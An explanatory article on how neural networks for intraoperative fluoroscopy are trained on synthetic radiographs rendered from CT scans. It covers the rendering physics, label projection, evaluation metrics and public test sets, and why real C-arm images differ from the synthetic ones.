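# Training surgical-guidance AI on synthetic radiographs: the gap to real fluoroscopy and what it means for reliability

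## What are synthetic radiographs, and why are surgical models trained on them?

A digitally reconstructed radiograph (DRR) is a synthetic X-ray image that a computer calculates from a CT scan. CT (computed tomography) combines X-ray measurements from many directions into a three-dimensional map of the body. Software can then place a simulated X-ray source and detector anywhere around that map and calculate the two-dimensional image they would produce. Researchers train AI models on these images, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, to interpret the X-rays surgeons take during an operation. They use synthetic images mainly because very few real images from operations are labeled with the correct answers.

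### Placing a screw from flat images

Fluoroscopy is X-ray imaging during a procedure, as single shots or live video. The usual machine is the C-arm, which has an X-ray source at one end of a movable arc and a detector at the other.

Surgeons depend on fluoroscopy when they repair a fracture at the back of the pelvis with an iliosacral screw, which runs from the side, through the hip bone, into the sacrum at the base of the spine. *Safety and efficacy of 2D-fluoroscopy-based iliosacral screw osteosynthesis* (Rommens, Nolte and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. The surgeon starts with an exact side view and looks for a trapezium-shaped area in the top segment of the sacrum, which is the safe corridor seen end-on. The surgeon holds a 2.8 mm drill bit against the buttock and shifts the tip until it falls on the centre of that area in the image, then cuts the skin there, turns the drill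 horizontal and pushes it through the muscle to the bone. The C-arm is then moved to take a front view, an inlet view (down into the pelvic ring) and an outlet view (up into it), each of which shows a different part of the drill's direction. The surgeon corrects the direction, drills, checks again at intervals, and then inserts a screw 7 or 8 mm thick.

None of these images shows depth. Each pixel records how much radiation got through everything between the source and the detector, so a drill tip that appears to be inside the bone may be in front of it or behind it. The surgeon has to work out the tip's position in three dimensions from several flat views, with little room for error. *Percutaneous Placement of Iliosacral Screws Under the Guidance of Axial View Projection* describes the screw corridor as tightest where the spinal canal and the L5 and S1 nerves surround it. *A simple approach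 for the preoperative assessment of sacral morphology* lists nerve injury from a misplaced screw, mainly to the L5 root, as a major complication.

Surgeons can misplace a screw without seeing the error on an X-ray. In a study by Rommens and colleagues, 28 patients with 56 screws later had CT scans, which showed that 20 of the screws had broken through the surface of the bone. Ordinary X-rays had shown none of these breaches, and the breaches didn't explain any patient's complaints. The clinic ordered CT only when it had doubts or a patient had complaints, so the breach rate is probably higher in this group than among all 207 screws in the study. Still, *Two-Dimensional Visualization of the Three-Dimensional Planned Sacroiliac Screw Corridor* reports misplacement rates of up to 24% in the wider literature. In the spine, where neighbouring vertebrae look alike, the flatness of X-ray images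 also contributes to operations on the wrong level.

A CT scan during surgery would supply the missing third dimension, but surgeons rarely have one because the scan is slow, the scanner gets in the way of surgical equipment, and the scan adds radiation (Borghesi, van Beurden and colleagues, 2026, *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration*). Surgeons therefore typically work with a 3D scan from before the operation and flat images taken during it.

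The pose, meaning the position and orientation of the C-arm relative to the patient, connects the CT scan to the live image. Because bone does not bend, six numbers are enough to describe its pose, three for rotation and three for shift. Anyone who knows the pose can match each pixel in the live image to a line through the CT scan, and can draw a planned screw path in the right place on the image.

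### What the models do

Common tasks include landmark detection, segmentation and tool detection. Landmark detection finds named anatomical points in the image, such as the centre of the femoral head. *X-ray-transform Invariant Anatomical Landmark Detection for Pelvic Trauma Surgery* (Bier, Unberath and colleagues, 2018) describes an early model trained to do this for the pelvis from any viewing direction. Segmentation assigns pixels to structures, such as the left femur or sacrum. Tool detection locates wires, screws and catheters.

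The fourth task, 2D/3D registration, is the search for the pose at which the earlier 3D scan matches the image on the screen. Classical software renders a DRR at a guessed pose, scores its match to the real image, adjusts the guess and repeats. Unberath, Gao and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-guided Interventions* (2021) that the score is a useful guide only near the correct pose, so the search settles on a wrong pose if the starting guess is poor. Someone therefore has to supply a good starting guess, often by clicking on landmarks during the operation.

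A neural network can take over that job. Grupp, Unberath and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Annotation of Hip Anatomy in Fluoroscopy*, had a network mark landmarks and outline bones, then passed both to a classical search. This recovered the pelvis to within 1° of rotation in 86% of images. A search that used only pixel intensities, with no human help, did so in 18%. Other models don't use landmarks and instead predict the six numbers that describe the pose directly.

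*2D Versus 3D Diffusion for In Silico Training* (Rapuri, Ko and colleagues, 2026) adds automatic C-arm positioning, planning during surgery and language interfaces for X-ray systems to the list. C-arm positioning matters because, according to *Augmented Reality-based Feedback for Technician-in-the-loop C-arm Repositioning* (2018), technicians find the right view by trial and error, and each attempt exposes the patient and staff to radiation. Another newer task is phase recognition, in which a model identifies the current step of the operation from the images.

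### Why real training images are scarce

All of these models need example images paired with the right answer. In diagnostic radiology, hospitals store every scan, often with a written report. In surgery, they archive only the few images that document the result of a procedure and lose the many that guided it (Unberath, Zaech and colleagues, 2018, *DeepDRR*). According to *Pelphix* (Killeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an operation usually involves several hundred images, taken at irregular moments and from widely different angles.

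The images that are saved lack labels, and pose is the hardest label to recover. Gopalakrishnan, Dey and colleagues (2025) note in *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* that saved X-rays almost never include the pose. A C-arm may write its angles into the image file, but those values leave out how the patient was lying relative to the machine, and registrations that started from them were often badly off. To obtain the true pose for an old image, a researcher has to register it to a CT scan of the same patient, which is the problem the model is supposed to solve. Experts can instead mark landmarks or outline bones by hand, but each additional image takes more of their time.

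A new instrument has no clinical images before its first use in a patient, yet its makers may want software that can find it on an X-ray from the first day. *Synthetic X‑ray‑driven tracking and control of miniature medical devices* uses synthetic training images because real data for its tiny experimental devices are incomplete and expensive.

### Why a DRR comes with exact labels

To make a DRR, the software first sets a pose and then computes the image by tracing each ray from source to detector through the CT volume, so the pose is already known. The same projection provides the other labels. Once someone has marked the femoral head in the CT scan, the software can compute the pixel where that point lands in any view. An outline of the sacrum drawn once in 3D can likewise be projected into every rendered image. Virtual wires and screws can be labelled the same way, because the software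 sets their positions.

Synthetic radiographs can be produced quickly and in large numbers. Killeen and colleagues simulated pelvic operations from 337 CT scans, 327 of them for training. In about five days on four graphics cards, they produced 229,488 training images, each with labels for bones, landmarks, safe corridors, wires and screws. Borghesi and colleagues reviewed 41 registration studies, including some on ultrasound, MRI and endoscopy, and found that 30 trained their models on synthetic data alone.

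The labels are exact only relative to the annotated CT scan, so a landmark that someone misplaced in the scan will be misplaced in every image rendered from it.

The larger worry is that a model trained this way has had no real X-rays in its training data. The sim-to-real gap means the differences between synthetic training images and real ones, and the loss of performance they cause. Killeen and colleagues' phase recognition model averaged 93.8% accuracy on simulated operations and 67.6% on a real procedure on one cadaver. Some of that drop had little to do with how the images looked. The simulation had set screw depths at random, and as a result the model often misclassified wire insertion as screw insertion.

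A silent failure is a wrong output that neither the system nor its users detect. A model that predicts pose returns six numbers for any image, and a wrong set looks much like a right one. None of the 41 methods reviewed by Borghesi and colleagues estimates uncertainty for individual cases.

### How researchers score the models

The most common score for registration is the mean target registration error, or mTRE. Researchers choose N points in the anatomy, place each one using the estimated pose and again using the reference pose (the pose they treat as correct), and average the distances between the two placements:

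mTRE = (1/N) × Σ ‖T_est(xᵢ) − T_ref(xᵢ)‖

Suppose the estimated pose is wrong only by a 1° rotation about some axis. A target 10 mm from the axis is then displaced by 0.17 mm and a target 100 mm away by 1.75 mm, so the mTRE for the two is 0.96 mm. If both targets were 100 mm from the axis, the same pose error would give an mTRE of 1.75 mm. Borghesi and colleagues warn that this dependence on the choice of points makes values from different papers hard to compare.

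Some papers measure error on the detector instead of in space, which can make a method look much more accurate than it is. An error in estimated depth moves the anatomy mostly along the X-rays, so its position in the image barely changes. Borghesi and colleagues cite a system called LXPose whose average error was below 1 mm in the image but above 11 mm in 3D, which is usually the error that matters to a surgeon steering a drill.

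The sub-millimetre success rate is the share of images that a method registers with an mTRE below 1 mm. This threshold is strict. Other papers count anything under 10 mm as a success, so a success rate means very little without its threshold. With targets at 10 and 100 mm, the 1° error above would pass even the 1 mm threshold, although one of the two points is 1.75 mm out of place.

Capture range is how far the starting guess can be from the correct position before registration stops working. In *3D–2D registration in endovascular image-guided surgery*, Mitrović, Likar and colleagues (2017) measured it by shifting 3D scans away from the correct position by known amounts, up to 20 mm, and running each method from there. They counted a final error under 2 mm as a success and set the capture range at the first 1 mm step where fewer than 95% of attempts succeeded. Their most robust method had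 a capture range of 18 mm with two views. Other authors define the term differently, so capture ranges from different papers may not be comparable.

The standard measure for segmentation is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). The network of Grupp and colleagues averaged 0.90 for the left femur and 0.63 for the upper sacrum. The score depends heavily on the size of the structure. In one study that Borghesi and colleagues discuss, a shift of about 7 mm gave a Dice score of 0.65 for blood vessels but 0.92 for the whole liver. A high score on a large organ is therefore weak evidence of precise alignment.

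### Two public test sets

Much of the evidence on real images comes from two small collections. One is DeepFluoro, which Grupp and colleagues made from six cadavers, three male and three female, with a median age of 88. It contains a CT scan of each lower torso and 366 fluoroscopic images of the pelvis and hips. There are between 24 and 111 images per cadaver, all taken with one model of C-arm. Each image has a reference pose, outlines of the bones and the positions of up to 14 landmarks. Rapuri and colleagues were still testing on these 366 images in 2026.

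Grupp and colleagues computed the reference poses in DeepFluoro with registration software that compared DRRs with each real image, which took about four minutes per image, and then inspected the results by eye. They dropped 33 of their 399 images because they could not confirm a good match. The remaining images may therefore be somewhat easier than those a C-arm typically produces, and their reference poses contain a small error. The hips also have none of the fractures or metal implants that bring many patients to surgery.

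The Ljubljana set, published as *Gold standard for 3D-2D registration of cerebral angiograms*, contains one 3D scan and two X-ray views from each of ten living patients treated for diseased blood vessels in the brain. The images are digital subtraction angiograms, which are made by filling the vessels with contrast dye and subtracting a picture taken without dye, so that mostly vessels remain. The 3D scan shows the same dye-filled vessels, and researchers render DRRs from it instead of from an ordinary CT.

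Its reference poses are more independent than those of DeepFluoro because they are based on markers attached to the patient and visible in both the scan and the X-rays, rather than on matching anatomy. The views also vary as clinical images do, since the doctors changed the zoom and moved the detector as they worked. But the dataset has only 20 images, so one more success or failure changes a method's success rate by five percentage points.

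## How is a CT scan turned into a labelled training image?

Software produces a training image from a CT scan and a C-arm pose. It first converts the values in the scan into attenuation, which is how much each part of the body weakens an X-ray beam. It then adds up the attenuation along the line from the source to each detector pixel and converts the total into the pixel's brightness. Finally, it projects the labels from the scan onto the image, varies the image's appearance and passes the image and labels to the network. Renderers, the programs that compute the images, differ mainly in how much physics they leave out.

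### From CT values to attenuation

A CT scan is a grid of small boxes (voxels), each with a value in Hounsfield units (HU). Water is 0 on this scale and air is −1000. The value gives the attenuation coefficient μ, which is the fraction of X-ray photons that a thin layer of the material removes from the beam, per unit of thickness:

μ = μ_water × (1 + HU/1000)

A voxel at 1000 HU attenuates X-rays twice as strongly as water. Simple renderers use only this attenuation value and treat the body as a single substance of varying density. More realistic renderers also need the material in each voxel, because attenuation changes with photon energy differently in bone than in soft tissue.

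The traditional way to tell the materials apart is to set thresholds on the HU value. Unberath and colleagues give a range of −150 to 300 HU for soft tissue and 200 to 3000 HU for bone. Bone that has lost mineral can fall between 200 and 300 HU, where the ranges overlap and a threshold may mislabel it as soft tissue.

Even loading the scan can introduce errors. The current documentation for DeepDRR, the simulator that Unberath and colleagues introduced in 2018, includes an instruction to check every import, because files differ in their HU offsets, slice order and origin. If the software reads the slices in reverse order, every training image made from that scan shows mirrored anatomy.

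### Choosing the pose

The software also needs the geometry of the C-arm. Gao, Killeen and colleagues (2022) copied a Siemens machine in *SyntheX*, a study of models trained on synthetic X-rays. The machine's detector has 1536 × 1536 pixels, each 0.194 mm wide, and sits 1020 mm from the source. For their hip images, they rotated the CT scan by a random angle between −45° and 45° and shifted it by up to 50 mm to the left or right, 20 mm towards the head or feet, and 100 mm forwards or backwards. Twenty CT scans gave them 18,000 training images and 2,000 validation images. For a flexible surgical robot, they used narrower ranges, 30° to either side and 10° towards the head or feet, but varied the distance from the source between 600 and 900 mm.

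These ranges determine which views the model learns. Surgeons begin placing an iliosacral screw with an exact side view, which is 90° away from a front view, so a model trained only on views within 45° of the front has no example of it.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues let users set the ranges in the terms that commercial C-arms use, so that clinicians can match the ranges to a procedure. Their networks require one fixed detector geometry, so the software first resamples each real image to that geometry.

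### Casting rays through the scan

For photons of a single energy, the Beer-Lambert law gives the number that reach a pixel:

I = I₀ × exp(−∫ μ(x) dl)

Here I₀ is the number of photons that leave the source towards the pixel, I is the number that arrive, and the integral adds up μ along the ray. Each centimetre of a uniform material removes the same fraction of the photons that reach it.

Because a CT scan consists of blocks, the integral becomes a sum over the voxels that the ray crosses. Gopalakrishnan and Golland (2022), in *Fast Auto-Differentiable Digitally Reconstructed Radiographs for Solving Inverse Problems in Intraoperative Imaging*, describe the most popular way to compute it, Siddon's method. A point on the ray is s + α(p − s), where s is the source, p is the pixel, and α runs from 0 at the source to 1 at the pixel. The ray meets the i-th voxel boundary in the x direction at

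αₓ(i) = (bₓ + iΔx − sₓ) / (pₓ − sₓ)

where bₓ is the position of the first boundary and Δx is the width of a voxel. The software does the same for the y and z directions and sorts all the α values. Each neighbouring pair then marks the stretch of the ray inside one voxel, and the integral becomes

∫ μ dl ≈ ‖p − s‖ × Σ (αₘ₊₁ − αₘ) × μₘ

where μₘ is the attenuation coefficient of the voxel between the two crossings. Other renderers sample the ray at evenly spaced points and interpolate between the nearest voxels.

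Some DRR programs output this sum directly as the image, which makes bone bright. A detector measures the photons that get through, so bone is dark in its raw signal. DeepDRR has a setting that switches between the two by taking the negative logarithm. The training images have to follow the same convention as the real images the model will receive.

### What a single energy leaves out

An X-ray tube emits photons over a wide range of energies. In their experiments Unberath and colleagues simulated a tube running at 120 kV behind 4.3 mm of aluminium, which filters out many of the weakest photons. For a full spectrum and several materials, the Beer-Lambert law becomes

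I(u) = ∫ p₀(E) × exp(−Σₘ (μ/ρ)ₘ(E) × Lₘ(u)) dE

where p₀(E) is the strength of the beam at energy E before it enters the body. The term (μ/ρ)ₘ(E) is the mass attenuation coefficient of material m, its attenuation per unit of density. Lₘ(u) is the density of that material added up along the ray to pixel u.

For example, a ray might cross 18 cm of soft tissue and 2 cm of cortical bone, the dense outer layer of bone. *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients* (Hubbell and Seltzer, 1996) lists values for soft tissue of 0.2688 cm²/g at 40 keV and 0.1823 cm²/g at 80 keV. For cortical bone, it lists 0.6655 cm²/g at 40 keV and 0.2229 cm²/g at 80 keV. NIST, the US standards institute that publishes these tables, gives densities of 1.06 g/cm³ for soft tissue and 1.92 g/cm³ for cortical bone.

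| | 40 keV | 80 keV |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue, μ per cm | 0.285 | 0.193 |
| Cortical bone, μ per cm | 1.278 | 0.428 |
| Total along the ray | 7.68 | 4.33 |
| Photons that get through | 0.046% | 1.31% |

If the beam starts with equal numbers of photons at the two energies, about 97% of those that reach the detector have 80 keV, and the average energy rises from 60 to about 79 keV. This effect, called beam hardening, occurs because the body removes a larger share of the lower-energy photons, leaving those that penetrate more easily.

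Beam hardening reduces the contrast of bone in thick parts of the body. With no soft tissue in the way, the 2 cm of bone reduces this two-energy beam as if μ were 0.69 per cm. Behind 18 cm of soft tissue, the effective μ is 0.50 per cm because few 40 keV photons reach the bone. The bone's contrast is therefore about 28% lower on a logarithmic scale. A DRR computed at one energy gives the bone the same contrast in both places.

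### Four ways to compute the detector image

Simple ray casting assumes one material, one photon energy, no noise and no scatter. Scattered photons change direction inside the body and hit the detector in the wrong place, which adds a smooth haze and lowers contrast.

xReg is a registration package with its own renderer. It applies a threshold to the HU values to separate air from anatomy before it casts the rays. According to Gao and colleagues, this increases the contrast between tissues and makes the image look more realistic, but it doesn't model any physical effect.

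Monte Carlo simulation follows photons one at a time and uses known probabilities to determine at random whether each is absorbed, deflected or let through. This reproduces beam hardening, scatter and the randomness of photon counts without adding them separately. It is the most realistic of the four methods and by far the slowest.

DeepDRR combines ray casting with neural networks to approximate the Monte Carlo result in much less time. It has four modules.

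The first is a segmentation network, which replaces the thresholds and labels every voxel as air, soft tissue or bone. Unberath and colleagues annotated 12 whole-body CT scans by hand, trained the network on ten and kept two for validation and testing. It misclassified 2.03% of voxels, with a standard deviation of 3.63%, so the error varied widely. According to the documentation, the network may not work as well on scans from other sources. Users can go back to thresholds, but may then need different ones for each dataset or even each body region.

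The second module casts rays through the labelled scan and applies the spectral form of the Beer-Lambert law, which reproduces beam hardening.

A third module, which users can switch off, estimates scatter with a ten-layer network trained on 330 Monte Carlo images. On 30 test images, its mean squared error was 6.4% of the total energy of the scatter image. The module covers only Rayleigh scatter, in which photons change direction without losing energy. Compton scatter, in which they also lose energy, accounts for much more of the scatter in soft tissue at most of the energies a C-arm uses. Unberath and colleagues argue that the omission probably doesn't matter for many applications, because most clinical machines reduce scatter before they display the image.

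The last module adds noise. Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that should receive N photons varies by about √N. Unberath and colleagues assumed a high-dose image with 500,000 photons emitted per pixel. In the two-energy example above, about 3,400 of these would reach the detector, and that count would vary by about 58, or 1.7%. At a tenth of the dose, the variation would be 5.4%. DeepDRR blurs this noise slightly, because signal leaks between neighbouring pixels in a real detector. It then adds electronic noise that is correlated along each row, because detectors read out their pixels row by row.

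| Method | Materials | Energies | Scatter | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ray casting | One | One | None | None |
| xReg | One, after a threshold removes air | One | None | None |
| DeepDRR | Air, soft tissue, bone; tools in later versions | Full spectrum | Rayleigh only, estimated by a network | Photon and electronic |
| Monte Carlo | Several, usually from thresholds | Full spectrum | Simulated photon by photon | Follows from the photon counts |

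In the first DeepDRR paper, a landmark-detection model failed on real cadaver images when trained on simple DRRs but worked when trained on DeepDRR images. The paper supported this only with example images.

### Speed, then and now

In 2018, DeepDRR took 2.0 seconds to generate an image of 615 × 479 pixels. A Monte Carlo program running on a graphics card took about four hours to simulate one image with 10 billion photons. At those speeds, the 20,000 hip images of the SyntheX study would take about 11 hours with DeepDRR and about nine years with Monte Carlo. DeepDRR's run time doesn't depend on the number of photons.

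Simple renderers have since become very fast. DiffDRR, which Gopalakrishnan and Golland published in 2022, rendered a 200 × 200 pixel image in 0.073 seconds and a 300 × 300 image in 0.17 seconds. Plastimatch, a widely used program running on an ordinary processor, took 2.9 seconds for the larger image. In an early benchmark on a newer graphics card, DiffDRR rendered 213 images a second and *nanodrr*, a rewrite of it, rendered 946. The October 2026 release of *nanodrr* is about 40 times as fast as DiffDRR. These figures don't compare directly with DeepDRR's 2 seconds, because the simple renderers' images have about a seventh as many pixels and leave out the spectrum, scatter and noise.

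The 2018 version of DeepDRR did not model metal. Version 1.2.2, from September 2025, can place several CT volumes and surface models of tools in one scene, assign a tool a material such as titanium, and output a mask of the pixels the tool covers.

### Projecting the labels

Projecting a landmark onto the detector takes a short calculation. Suppose the centre of the femoral head lies 620 mm from the source, measured along the central ray, and 10 mm to one side of that ray. On a detector 1020 mm from the source, it appears 10 × 1020/620 = 16.5 mm from the centre, which is about 85 pixels on the Siemens detector. If the landmark were 10 mm closer to the source, its projection would move by only 1.4 pixels, so even an exact 2D label gives little information about depth.

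To outline each bone, the software casts rays through the 3D segmentation instead of the CT values. A pixel belongs to the left femur if its ray passes through that bone. The femur and pelvis overlap in many views, so the same pixel can belong to both, and each bone needs its own mask.

For the hip, Gao and colleagues marked 14 landmarks in the CT scans by hand and used an automatic method to segment six bone structures. The flexible robot needed no manual annotation, because they created 100 digital models of it in different bends and calculated the positions of its parts from the bend.

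A projected label can also mark something that no one could see in the X-ray. Gao and colleagues trained another model to outline COVID-19 lesions in chest X-rays, using labels projected from lesions that a network had found in CT scans. The labels for the real test images came from the X-rays themselves, in which small or faint lesions are easy to miss. The training and test labels were therefore based on different definitions of a lesion.

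### Changing the look and training the network

Most training pipelines alter each image before the network processes it. Domain randomization means varying the look of synthetic images widely so that the network relies on features that remain recognizable, such as the shape of a bone. The regular version in SyntheX adds random noise, changes the brightness curve and crops the image to 90% of its width and height. The strong version adds up to two more changes from a list of 11. One swaps dark and bright, and another replaces 10% of the pixels with black, white or random specks. Others blur the image, blank out a rectangle, or stretch parts of it. Many of the resulting images don't look like anything a C-arm would produce.

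If the software shifts or stretches an image, it has to do the same to the outlines and landmarks. These changes are harder to handle when the network predicts pose, because a stretched image may not match any possible pose of the C-arm.

In SyntheX, a single network learned to outline the bones and find the landmarks. For each landmark, it had to produce a map with a bright spot at the right place, or an empty map if the landmark wasn't visible. The training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, gave equal weight to the overlap of the outlines and the error in the maps. For the hip, the network was trained on the 18,000 images 30 times in batches of five, or 108,000 updates. Gao and colleagues then kept the version that scored best on the 2,000 validation images, which were also synthetic, so performance on real X-rays did not affect the choice.

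Faster renderers have made it unnecessary to store a training set. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' software renders tens of thousands of images a minute during training, each from a new random pose. The network predicts the pose, and the software compares the prediction with the pose used to render the image.

### Renderers that also refine the pose

A network's first estimate of the pose is often too rough to guide a drill. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' networks were typically off by 20 to 40 mm. Pose refinement improves the estimate in steps by comparing rendered DRRs with the real image.

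At each step the software must choose how to change the six numbers of the pose. The gradient of the match score with respect to the pose is how much the score changes for a small change in each number, so the software can use it to adjust all six at once in the direction that improves the match fastest. Without a direct way to compute the gradient, it has to change the numbers slightly, one at a time, and render a new image for each change, or try many poses and keep the best. In tests by Gopalakrishnan and Golland, obtaining the gradient took 35 milliseconds with DiffDRR's automatic method and 400 milliseconds by changing the numbers one at a time.

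A differentiable renderer supplies this gradient. In *Generalizing Spatial Transformers to Projective Geometry with Applications to 2D/3D Registration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain that the gradient had been hard to get because the standard mathematical description of a projection is a matrix linking every voxel to every pixel, and calculating the gradient from it takes too much memory. Even for a small scan of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels and an image of 128 × 128 pixels, the matrix has about 34 billion entries, or 137 gigabytes at four bytes each.

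Their renderer, ProST, avoids the matrix. It places sample points along every ray, moves them all according to the pose, interpolates the CT values at the new positions, and sums those values along each ray. Each step has a simple derivative, and standard machine-learning software can chain the derivatives from the match score back to the pose. DiffDRR makes this possible for Siddon's method by rewriting it as operations on large arrays of numbers.

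Ordinary match scores are a useful guide only near the correct pose, so the ProST team trained a network to produce a better score. The correct pose is known in simulation, so they could penalise the network whenever its gradient pointed away from the shortest path to that pose. They tested it on 150 simulated registrations that started, on average, about 42 mm and 21° off. Using an ordinary score alone left a median error of 38 mm. Using the learned score first and switching to the ordinary one near the end reduced the median to 0.25 mm, but the mean was still 7.8 mm because some runs ended far from the correct pose. On ten real X-rays of a cadaver, with ten starting poses each, the median error was 2.9 mm, even though the starting poses were closer.

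Gopalakrishnan and Golland tested DiffDRR by matching one DRR to another from the same chest CT, with starting errors drawn from ranges of 120° and 60 mm. Of 1,000 runs, 745 converged, in 1.9 seconds on average. In one of the 255 failures, the search ended at a view from the wrong direction that still seemed to show two lungs. They detected such failures by requiring a near-perfect correlation of 0.999 between the two images. This check would not work in an operating room, because a real X-ray and a DRR would hardly ever match that closely, even at the correct pose.

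DiffDRR leaves out scatter, and the DiffDRR paper acknowledges that the images aren't realistic. Registration can tolerate this better than one might expect because the score used in the paper's test, normalized cross-correlation, compares only the pattern in the images and ignores overall differences in brightness and contrast.

A differentiable renderer can serve both training and refinement, as it does in DiffPose, the system presented in *Intraoperative 2D/3D Image Registration via Differentiable X-ray Rendering* (Gopalakrishnan, 2024). Before the operation, the renderer produces DRRs of the patient's own CT scan from random poses, and a network learns to predict those poses. During the operation, the network estimates the pose from the real X-ray, and the software refines that estimate with gradients from the same renderer. Using one renderer is convenient, but anything missing from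 its images is missing from both stages. DeepDRR cannot be used for this refinement because it isn't differentiable, and its documentation recommends ProST or DiffDRR to users who need a gradient.

Pose searches that use gradients aren't always more successful than those that don't. Gopalakrishnan describes gradient-free searches as too slow for use during surgery and often poor at finding the right pose. *Differentiable Forward and Back-Projector for Rigid Motion Estimation in X-ray Imaging* (2025), however, reports mixed results from comparing a new differentiable renderer with DiffDRR and with CMA-ES, a gradient-free method that tries groups of poses and moves towards the best ones. DiffDRR took 7.8 times as long as the new renderer and succeeded about as often. CMA-ES took 3.4 times as long as the new renderer, but its success rate was about 8% higher, probably because a group of trial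 poses can reach past a false optimum, whereas a gradient describes only the slope at the current pose.

Other researchers want to avoid rendering during surgery. *Learning Dense 2D-3D Correspondence for X-ray-to-CT Registration of Knee Bones* (2026) criticises DiffPose and its successor as fragile because they need a good first estimate and must keep rendering during the operation. It proposes a network that matches pixels in the X-ray to points in the CT scan. A standard geometric calculation then gives the pose without further rendering.

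## How does a real fluoroscopic image differ from a synthetic one?

Real fluoroscopic images differ from DRRs in their appearance, the objects they show, the C-arm setup, and changes in the patient's body since the CT scan. Any of these differences can mislead a network, because it learns whatever patterns predict the right answer in its training images, including patterns that hold only in simulation. For example, if every training image shows the thighs in the same position relative to the pelvis, the network may judge pelvic tilt partly from the thigh bones and make errors when the patient's leg is bent.

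### Appearance

Simple renderers leave out the X-ray spectrum, scatter and noise, and even detailed ones simplify the machine. *MedShift* (2025), a study of synthetic and real skull X-rays, lists several effects that its simulator only approximates. The X-ray source is a small spot instead of a point, which blurs edges, and the detector adds more blur. The image is also affected by the grid that absorbs scattered photons and by the heel effect, which makes the beam weaker on one side. A network trained on evenly lit images could misclassify this gradual change in brightness as a change in tissue. The real images in *MedShift* show a physical model of a skull on one Philips system at three radiation settings, so image quality varies even when the machine and the object stay the same.

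The C-arm's software then adjusts contrast, sharpens edges and suppresses noise before the surgeon sees the image. Manufacturers usually keep the details of this processing private, so a renderer can't easily copy it. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that networks generally did better on scanners from the same manufacturer as their training images, but it didn't cover C-arms or networks trained on DRRs. Few studies have measured how much performance a DRR-trained network loses when it moves from one C-arm model to another.

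CT scans are also coarser than X-ray images. Gao and colleagues used hip scans with voxels of 0.5 to 1 mm, while detector pixels can be as small as 0.2 mm. Magnification widens the difference because the beam spreads out between the patient and the detector. If a bone is 620 mm from the source and the Siemens detector is at 1020 mm, a 0.5 mm voxel covers 0.82 mm of the detector, or about four pixels, and a 1 mm voxel covers about eight. A DRR may therefore lack fine bone texture and hairline cracks. Most networks avoid part of this problem by shrinking their input. Reducing the 1536-pixel Siemens image to 360 pixels, one of the sizes Gao and colleagues tested, makes each pixel 0.83 mm wide, about the width of a projected 0.5 mm voxel.

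Reversed contrast, with bone bright in the DRR and dark in the real image, is easier to fix. Chen and Kong (2026), in *Patient-Agnostic Synthetic Pretraining for Efficient Patient-Specific Intraoperative 2D/3D Registration*, convert one into the other with

Ĩ = 1 − log(1 + I) / log(1 + I₀)

where I is the rendered value at a pixel and I₀ is the maximum used for scaling. A ray through air alone comes out white and the most strongly attenuated ray comes out black. Butoi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *FleXray*, take a different approach. Their model outlines 60 structures across the whole body and trains mostly on synthetic images. They invert half of the training images at random, so that the network cannot rely on bone being bright or dark.

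Clinical images often also contain text, such as a letter marking the patient's left or right side. Butoi and colleagues stamp an "L" or "R" at a random place on a quarter of their training images. They could not measure how well this works on heavily annotated images, because none of their labelled test sets contains many such images.

### Instruments, implants and contrast agent

A preoperative CT scan contains none of the wires, screws and retractors that the surgeon later uses. Surgical drapes barely weaken X-rays, but nearby clamps and cables can show up in the fluoroscopic image, as can the surgeon's hand.

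Thick metal stops most of the photons that reach it, hiding the anatomy in front of it and behind it. It also adds long, sharp edges, which a network may mistake for the edge of a bone. Metal can also mislead pose refinement. If the real image contains a screw and the DRR does not, the two cannot match fully even at the correct pose, and the search may drift to a wrong pose that reduces the mismatch.

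Some training scans contain metal from earlier operations. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained one version of their model on 2,245 CT and MR scans, some of which showed fractures and implants. Butoi and colleagues also relied on whatever hardware their CT scans contained. They report failures on severe trauma and other unusual cases, and attribute these partly to the lack of simulated implants and surgical hardware. They don't give a separate score for images with hardware.

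Developers can add an instrument to the simulation if they know its shape, as Gao and colleagues did with their flexible surgical robot. They tested the resulting network on 264 real X-rays of the robot in cadavers. It outlined the robot with a Dice score of 0.860, compared with 0.406 for a network trained on a small set of real images. The two networks located the ends of the robot about equally well, with average errors of 2.13 mm for the first and 1.90 mm for the second. This is good evidence that a network can learn from synthetic images to find a known instrument, but it doesn't show how a network for hip anatomy performs when an unfamiliar instrument covers part of the hip.

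Public test sets make it hard to measure how much an implant reduces the accuracy of pose estimates. The cadaver hips in DeepFluoro have no implants. *Veriserum* (2025) provides real two-plane fluoroscopy of knee implants, but without soft tissue or a patient's anatomy around them. To measure the effect, researchers need images of the same anatomy with and without metal, each with a reliable reference pose.

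A network can also find an object that isn't there. *Development of an Unpaired Deep Neural Network for Synthesizing X-ray Fluoroscopic Images* (2025) describes a network that makes DRRs look like fluoroscopic images for use in radiotherapy, where doctors may implant small metal markers to track a tumour. In one image, the network mistook a small dark spot formed by overlapping organs for a marker. The paper attributes the error to the small number of training examples with markers.

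Contrast agent also changes the image, by making blood vessels visible for a short time. The 3D scan may not show the same vessels. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues registered X-rays of four newborns with a rare malformation of a brain vein to MR scans that showed only large arteries. The X-rays also showed tiny vessels and draining veins. The median error was still 2.3 mm, so the large arteries were enough for the software to align the images. Training a network to outline the small vessels would be harder, because a scan that doesn't show them can't provide their labels.

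### C-arm settings and unusual views

During a procedure, the operator may narrow the beam with metal shutters (collimation), shift the detector or change the zoom. Collimation adds a dark border with straight edges and can cut off landmarks that were visible in every training image. Shifting the detector or zooming changes where each point of the body appears in the image.

These changes matter most when the software has to work out distances. If it uses a source-to-detector distance that is 2.2% too long, it has to place a bone 2.2% too far from the source to match the bone's size in the image. For a bone 620 mm from the source, that is an error of about 14 mm. If the software has the centre of the detector wrong by 10 mm, it places the bone about 6 mm too far to one side. In both cases, the DRR may still match the image well.

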